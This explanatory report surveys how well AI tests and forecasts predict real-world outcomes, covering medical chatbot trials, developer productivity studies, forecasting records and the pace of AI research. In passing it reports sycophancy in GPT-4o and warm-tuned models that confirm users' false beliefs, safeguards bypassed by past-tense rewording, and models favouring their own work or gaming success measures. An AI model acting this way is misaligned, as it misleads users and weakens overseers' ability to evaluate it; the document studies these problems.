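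Developers can pay people to attack a model before release, as OpenAI does for its most advanced models. If ten specialists each need 40 hours to find a serious failure, that is useful evidence of how hard the model is to break. To estimate a failure rate from this, the developer would also have to predict how many people will try to break the model, how skilled they will be, and how quickly they will share what works, none of which can be derived from a theorem about computation or intelligence.

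### People who adapt

Even users who aren't trying to break a system change what they ask of it. OpenAI found that by 2025 people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. Test requests from 2024 would have given such conversations too little weight, and flattery can do more damage in them than in a request to fix a spreadsheet. OpenAI said in its first statement about the update, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time".

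Zhou and colleagues give examples of how users adapt. Students who use a chatbot for homework may learn where it tends to go wrong and stop relying on it there. Over a longer period, users change what they ask for based on where they have come to expect success or failure, and they may lose some ability to solve problems alone. The first adaptation reduces the harm from a system's errors, but the second can increase it.

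A better system can therefore lead to worse results. Suppose 10% of a coding assistant's repairs are faulty, and the firm's programmers review 90% of all repairs and catch every fault in those they review. Then 1% of the repairs reach customers with a fault. A new version makes half as many mistakes, so the programmers trust it more and review only half of its repairs. Now 2.5% reach customers with a fault, even though the assistant's own error rate halved, as forecast.

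The forecast can also change what people do. If the firm learns that the assistant is likely to fail on old payment code, it may stop using the assistant there, and most of the predicted failures will never happen. One remedy is to make the forecast conditional, for example by predicting how many faults will reach customers if programmers review half of the repairs. The firm can then compare that review rate with its own and revise the forecast as its programmers' habits change.

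## Do test results predict what happens when people use the system?

Bengio and colleagues give three causes of the evaluation gap, the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how it performs in real use. Many tests fail to measure the ability their makers intended. Good performance in a test may not carry over to real use, and testers can't think of every way a system might fail. For example, some safeguards that stop a harmful request let it through when the user puts it in the past tense.

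Researchers can design better tests and search more widely for failures, but they have to study people using the system to learn whether its test performance carries over to actual use.

### Chatbots as medical advisers

In autumn 2024, a team led by University of Oxford researchers tested whether chatbots help the public decide what to do about symptoms (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Nature Medicine, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

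The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The group without chatbots chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

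The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user added more later. The models' replies also depended on small differences in wording. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

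More information was lost between the conversation and the user's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

A rough calculation shows why a better model might not have helped much. The models mentioned a relevant condition in conversation 72% as often as they named one when working alone, and users named one about half as often as the models mentioned one:

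0.95 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34

If the model had been perfect on its own and the other two factors had stayed the same, the users' result would have risen only to about 36%. A model that asked better questions or explained its advice more clearly could have raised that result much more.

Ordinary tests did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also had another model play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. OpenAI's deployment simulation avoided this problem by replaying real users' messages.

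The participants weren't ill, and all three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't apply to current chatbots. But the gap also appears among trained users. The Oxford researchers cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which language models improved doctors' diagnoses only marginally. In both studies, the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of real use, covering more than 300,000 medical conversations, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

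### Models trained to sound warm

Training a model to sound warmer can also widen the gap between its test results and its behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that were given further training to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, confirming users' false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

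Bengio and colleagues conclude that some harms appear only after release. However, the researchers found these errors by experiment, so a developer could look for them before release. The developer would need to test the version customers will get, with its final tone, and include conversations in which the user is wrong.

### Does AI make programmers faster?

METR ran the best-known trial of AI in software work between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 jobs from their own open-source projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which jobs they could use AI for. According to METR (2026), the jobs took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points on average, which means they thought it saved them about a fifth of their time.

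That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. Even at the time, METR (2025) considered the conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" much more robust than the conclusion that AI slows developers down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

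METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had not submitted some jobs. One developer avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save half an hour on eight of them and eight hours on each of the other two. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial measures a saving of 5%, but the saving across all ten is 20%. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it can't tell from its trial by how much.

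Asking people directly avoids this problem, but people misjudge their own speed, as the first trial showed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The two can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might quickly build an interactive data display that adds little to the project.

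Respondents also estimated that in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable. Most of them had not taken part in that trial, and they were judging value instead of time, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

### More code, but not many more releases

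*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a business software company using company records, which don't depend on anyone's memory. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that normally go to a reviewer before they join the main program. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

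The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues whose use had not changed. They attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the growth occurred among all developers at the same time, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it was due to AI.

The share of changes that reversed an earlier change did not rise, but the number of reversals per developer grew by about 1.4 times because there were many more changes. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, as automated reviewers took over much of the work. The steady share of reversals is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

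In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed software further towards the customer, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

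| What the researchers counted | Amount after adopting AI, as a multiple of the amount without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. This is compatible with the doubling He and colleagues found, because they counted pull requests rather than releases, and pull requests also more than doubled on GitHub. Before a release, people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare the finished product.

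Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and the human effort at the next stage are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both are equally important (an assumption made here for illustration), the output of that stage is

Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3).

X is the amount of code and H is the amount of human effort. Both equal 1 before AI, as does output. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort doubles, output reaches about 2.3.

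Releases are an imperfect measure of progress, because one release can contain many more improvements than the last. The data also leave out most business software, which is what the company in the other study sells. But people don't seem to be using more new software either. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had generally grown in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

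The company's records also allow a direct but weak check on whether better models lead to more output. Anthropic released three models during the study, two of which seemed at the time to be large advances in coding. He and colleagues found no clear sign that AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after any of the releases. But few developers were still working without AI by then, and the comparison would miss any benefit that reached everyone at once.

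The age of the code made a clearer difference. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been due to chance. A firm that mostly maintains an old payment system should therefore expect less than the company's average gain.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models have to gather context and use tools, and that Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to people. They say benchmarks can be misleading about such work because their tasks are often easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks, and the difficulty is often set by what earlier models could do rather than what people can do.

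Hong reports that in the November 2026 results, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher, although the two were nearly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a gap that large would correspond to about nine points on the index. A month earlier, the previous versions, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had shared the lead on Epoch's tasks with an average of 65%. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index overall but three points behind it on software engineering. Models with nearly equal overall index scores therefore performed similarly at work in one comparison and very differently in the other.

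Some weaknesses Epoch found would be hard to detect with questions that have a single right answer. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so a firm that let a model grade such tasks could get the wrong result. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, though. All the tasks come from one research organisation, so a law firm or a hospital might rank the models differently.

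### When tests do predict use

A test is more likely to predict how a system performs in real use when it gives the system the same inputs that users do. The Oxford models did well when they received a doctor's full description, but worse when they had only what users chose to tell them. OpenAI's forecasts of misconduct had the advantage of realistic inputs because they used real conversations.

Tests also predict better when they measure the outcome that matters. A tester can directly measure whether a reply contains forbidden content, because that depends only on the reply, but whether a patient goes to hospital also depends on the patient. Similarly, a test of code writing can predict how much code a firm will produce, but it is a poor guide to how much the firm will release if reviewers are already the bottleneck.

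Suppose the firm wants its assistant to convert 10,000 old files to a new format overnight, and a program can fully check each result. If the assistant correctly converts 190 of 200 randomly chosen files, the firm can expect it to convert about 95% of the rest correctly. The test is a good guide because the 200 files come from the same collection as the rest and no user affects the result. The assistant's score on a public benchmark would be a much weaker guide. The 200-file test would also be a much weaker guide to how much time the assistant will save the firm's programmers on other work.

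### What field trials can and cannot add

A field trial tests a system under real working conditions. If the researchers decide at random who uses the system, or on which jobs, they can separate its effect from differences between people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, for example, the developers who adopted AI early were already much more productive than the others. A trial also captures the effects of how people word requests, check answers and change their habits.

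Trials are poor at detecting rare harms. The three chatbot groups in the Oxford trial produced 1,800 answers. Even if none of those answers had shown a particular failure, its true rate could have been as high as 1 in 600, by the rule of three. Replaying a million old conversations can reveal much rarer faults, but only if the faults show up in the model's reply.

Short trials can also miss gains that come with practice. He and colleagues estimate that output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and that most of the later gain came with accumulated use. The second estimate is less certain, because productive developers may use AI more. In long trials, the system may be out of date before the results appear. The Oxford researchers, for example, collected their data in 2024 and published in 2026. METR adds that trials may become more expensive as AI improves, because someone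 still has to do the comparison jobs without it.

The coding firm could run its own trial by choosing at random which repairs the assistant may work on. It should count the time programmers spend reviewing and correcting the assistant's work, and record any faults that reach customers. The trial would need many repairs, because METR's 246 jobs gave an interval 37 percentage points wide, and halving that would take about four times as many. If the assistant saves each programmer four hours in a 40-hour week, or 10%, the firm would need roughly 1,000 repairs to have a reasonable chance of distinguishing that from no saving. If the vendor replaces the model during the trial, the firm will have to analyse the two versions separately, with fewer repairs for each.

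## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress and its effects been?

Decisions about hiring, safety rules or new laws depend on what AI will be able to do years from now. Enough forecasts have reached their target dates since 2021 to check their accuracy. Most forecasts of AI capabilities underestimated how fast AI would improve. Forecasts of economic effects look more accurate so far, partly because most forecasters expected little change and partly because nobody can measure the effects well enough to prove the forecasts wrong.

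### How people make these forecasts

The simplest way to forecast is to extend a trend, as scaling laws do for training error. The result depends heavily on the scale on which the trend is assumed to be a straight line. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 5% to 10% in a year. Adding five points a year gives 25% after three more years. But scores often follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of a right answer grow by a constant factor each year. In this example the odds rose from 1 to 19 to 1 to 9, a factor of about 2.1, and three more years at that rate give a score of 51%.

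A second method is to ask experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the usual problems with surveys: the wording affects the answers, the people who reply may not be typical, and any figure in the question pulls estimates towards it. Some researchers use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and then revise their own. Others question the same people repeatedly to see who updates well. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its report because one question had asked panellists to predict other people's judgements rather than give their own.

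In a forecasting tournament, everyone answers the same questions and the organisers score the answers. Each question has a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome. Tournaments often include superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests, which were mostly about geopolitics.

Scenarios describe how events might unfold. For example, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) presents three levels of disruption to the US job market that Anthropic outlined. A scenario can help a government prepare, but nobody can score its accuracy unless it includes probabilities or specific figures.

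### Two early contests

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, sponsored a contest in which forecasters predicted benchmark scores for the following summer. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the best model scored about 50%. Progress was also faster than expected on a broad test of knowledge, but slower than expected on a test of how well image classifiers identify images altered to fool them.

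In the second, larger contest, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts between June and October 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

They were less equal on AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. The Brier scores for this question, where lower is better, are:

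Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95
Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If no system had reached the standard, both groups would have scored below 0.01. One such result doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, since about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen. The evidence comes from errors in the same direction on many questions.

Some of the tournament's biggest disagreements are still unresolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%.

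### Todd's scorecard

In the most useful recent check, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months.

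| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
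| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd made the FrontierMath forecast in August 2025 and was more bullish than most. He also predicted 97% for 2030, a level AI came close to more than three years early. He gives two reasons for his errors. He had assumed that progress, which sped up in 2024, might slow down again. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on the right scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

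Even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI very quickly comes to outperform people, underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point. Todd reports that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so it overestimated the speed of other developments.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and many of them come from the institute's expert panel, so his scorecard largely measures that panel's accuracy. The panel's first results fit his ranking of the groups. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of forecasts fell well short of what AI company leaders were warning of. But they also found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in expert forecasts, so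 some individuals may have been nearly right even where the median was too slow.

The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), which tracks prominent public predictions, gives the opposite impression. By September, four of the five predictions it had settled had been too optimistic, including Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five is a very small sample, and the ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, which are more likely to be extreme. Still, Hinton's and Altman's predictions concern changes in working life, whereas the largest misses in Todd's table concern test scores.

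### Did anyone foresee the mathematics?

The largest recent surprise was in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and calls this unprecedented in the history of science. One recent result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, by an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models.

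The results extended beyond famous problems. On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

Specialists had not expected this. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens writes that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. These are seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved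 one of the other six in September 2026, though nobody has formally validated the result yet.

The expert panel came closer than the earlier survey, whose median was 28 years too late. The panel's median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040. If the chance were the same every year for 15 years, that would be about 6% a year, so the panel treated success by late 2026 as unlikely but possible. Todd put the chance by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems that already have known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

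Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but when many people make bold predictions, at least one usually turns out to be correct. To know whether to trust his next prediction, we would need to score all his earlier ones, including those that have been forgotten.

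### What has AI done to growth and jobs?

Todd judges that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Checking this requires estimating what output and employment would have been without AI, and economists disagree about how to do that.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates the effect of building data centres on US output. Spending on them and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Counting all of that as extra output would overstate the effect about fourfold, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Furman assumes that it imports 75%, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP as domestic spending. He also ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the boom. The difference in GDP was again about 0.3%, or 0.6% when he included the rise in share prices that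 accompanied the boom.

Furman stresses that this is one model, "not the definitive truth". If the import share were 85%, the spending at home would fall to 0.2% of GDP. The estimate also covers only spending on building AI, not any benefit from using it. Furman thinks a small productivity gain may have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that the recent rise in productivity growth probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. A forecast of higher growth in 2026 could therefore have been right for a reason largely unrelated to what AI systems can do.

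The effects of AI on jobs are even harder to assess. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs by the report's definition, compared with about 33.4 million if employment had kept to its path from 2005 to 2019. The report attributes the gap of 1.5 million to people never being hired, rather than to layoffs. It lists AI, high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

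The size of the gap depends on the assumed path and on which jobs are counted. If white-collar employment had grown about two thirds of a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019 for some other reason, there would be no gap. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Levanon, chief economist of the same institute, finds a gap twice as large for a different group of office-based sectors. He argues that the pandemic can't explain it, because employment in those sectors had returned to its old trend by late 2022 and only then fell behind. But the same pattern could appear if employers had hired too many people by late 2022 and then hired fewer over the next few years.

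The timing of white-collar job losses doesn't settle whether AI caused them. White-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, when AI systems were far weaker than they are now. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) says the cuts began long before AI advances threatened wider job losses, and that the same sectors kept increasing their output.

Comparing industries gives better evidence. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. *You're (not) Hired*, a study of US Census Bureau data, finds that hiring of young workers in the industries most exposed to AI fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. But when the study adds another comparison group, it finds some signs that the trends had already shifted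 around the start of the pandemic.

A forecast that white-collar employment will fall below 31 million by a certain date is easy to score, but a forecast that AI will eliminate 1.5 million jobs is hard to score unless the forecaster also says in advance how to estimate the number of jobs there would be without AI. Because that number is uncertain, the forecasters who expected no large effect on employment can't yet be sure they were right. If AI caused the whole gap, it has already removed more than 4% of the white-collar jobs that would otherwise exist.

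### Would a correction have helped?

Forecasts of AI capability have mostly underestimated progress, including one forecast of when AI would match top human forecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) recounts that the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched top human forecasters on the institute's benchmark, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

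*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that successive expert surveys have consistently moved towards earlier dates for highly capable AI. A good forecaster can't predict the direction of their next revision, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now.

A simple correction would have more than halved the error in Todd's FrontierMath forecast. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for the end of 2030. If in August 2025 he had drawn an S-shaped curve through those two forecasts and assumed that progress would be twice as fast, his forecast for the end of 2026 would have been about 66%, the level the original curve gives for April 2028. His error would have fallen from 62 percentage points to 28. Todd says he corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards.

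The same correction, doubling the predicted pace, would have made other forecasts less accurate. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may already be too high. Doubling the pace would also have worsened the predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and, as far as anyone can tell, the forecasts of little economic change. So the correction should apply to forecasts of test scores and similar measures of capability, but not automatically to forecasts of effects that depend on employers, customers and laws.

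Even for capability, the many errors are weaker grounds for a correction than they appear. Most of the recent errors concern the same few models over the same 18 months, so they are closer to one large error than to many independent ones. If progress slows, forecasters who have just doubled their estimates will overestimate it. It is safer to widen the range on the early side, so that a forecast centred on 2030 also gives 2027 a meaningful probability.

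### What a release decision needs

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to give a new coding agent to all its customers or to 1% of them. A useful forecast would give the probability of a specific outcome by a deadline under each option. For example, using invented figures, the chance of at least 100 confirmed cases of deleted customer data within 90 days might be 8% if all customers get the agent and 0.2% if 1% do. A forecast that the agent is "low-risk" wouldn't help the developer choose. The developer should decide beforehand what probability it would accept, and the forecast should list the early results that would change it.

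A forecast should come with the forecaster's record on similar questions and the score of a simple baseline, such as predicting that the previous model's rate will hold. A good general record isn't enough, because accuracy can vary by subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, across about a million settled questions, group forecasts generally matched how often events occurred but were systematically biased in some of the areas with the greatest consequences.

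AI systems can now supply such forecasts cheaply. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by so little that chance could easily explain the difference. However, most forecasting contests ask whether something will happen, whereas a release decision depends on what will happen *if* the developer releases the system. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

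Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because the developer takes only one of the options. If it releases systems only when the predicted risk is below 5%, nobody will learn whether predictions of 30% were accurate. The developer can partly avoid this problem by also asking for forecasts about tests it will run whatever it decides, such as how often an agent will delete the wrong file in 10,000 simulated jobs. It can score those forecasts before any customer uses the system, although accurate forecasts of test results don't guarantee accurate forecasts of what customers will do.

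## Is the understanding of AI behaviour falling behind capability?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. He warned that AI's growing ability to build its successors could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Testing that claim requires comparing how fast capability and understanding are growing. Researchers have a rough measure of capability growth but none for understanding. The best substitutes for a measure of understanding are how long tests stay useful, what outside evaluators can establish before a release, and whether anyone can explain why a model is safe.

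### How fast are the models improving?

The most direct evidence on capability is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

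Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

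Lewis's objection that such indices can't show whether progress is speeding up applies here too, but other measures also point to acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which curve best predicted data held back from the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four, apparently due to reasoning models. One of the three was METR's time horizon, which doesn't depend on an index. There is therefore much better evidence that progress has sped up than that its pace has doubled.

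Readers can't check the most important part of METR's argument. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the reasons for crediting AI are among the missing parts. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. METR also found nothing obvious that would stop further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

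An earlier document had also left out information from its public version. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

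### How long does a test last?

If capability grows faster, tests wear out sooner. The S-shaped curve behind the Epoch index gives the time T that a benchmark takes to go from a starting score s₀ to a score s₁ at which it no longer separates the leading models:

T = [ln(s₁/(1 − s₁)) − ln(s₀/(1 − s₀))] / (a × v)

Here a is the benchmark's slope, and v is how many index points the best models gain each year. For a rise from 5% to 90%, the numerator is 5.1. With a slope of 0.1 and a gain of 15 points a year (an invented figure), the benchmark lasts 3.4 years. If the gain doubles to 30 points a year, it lasts 1.7 years. Test makers would then have to replace their benchmarks twice as often, or build each one to cover a wider range of difficulty.

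Four well-known tests have lasted between about a month and three and a half years:

| Test | Published | Little room left by | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | March 2021 | September 2024 (about 95%) | 3.5 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 (80.9%, with many of the remaining problems faulty) | 1.5 years |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | September 2026 (94%) | just under 2 years |
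| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026 | February 2026 (nearly saturated) | about 1 month |

The last row, which relies on METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), exaggerates the decline in how long tests last, because METR had enlarged an older set of tasks, many of which had been in use for longer. The tests also started at different levels of difficulty. FrontierMath lasted longer than SWE-bench Verified partly because the first models tested on it solved almost none of its problems. The table is therefore good evidence that tests now don't last long, but only weak evidence that the time they last is shrinking.

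A test's short life matters less if a replacement is ready, but METR didn't publish measurements with much longer tasks until November, about nine months after that progress report. In the meantime, it struggled to measure the strongest models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved so many of METR's hard tasks that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also saturated by August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and the company rated the risk from automated research "low" with less conviction than before.

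### What can outsiders establish before a release?

A full METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, but in June METR ran only a minimal set of tasks on Claude Mythos 5, and the results didn't establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend in earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It had also seen the model misread subtle instructions and focus on the wrong measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR said that a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information.

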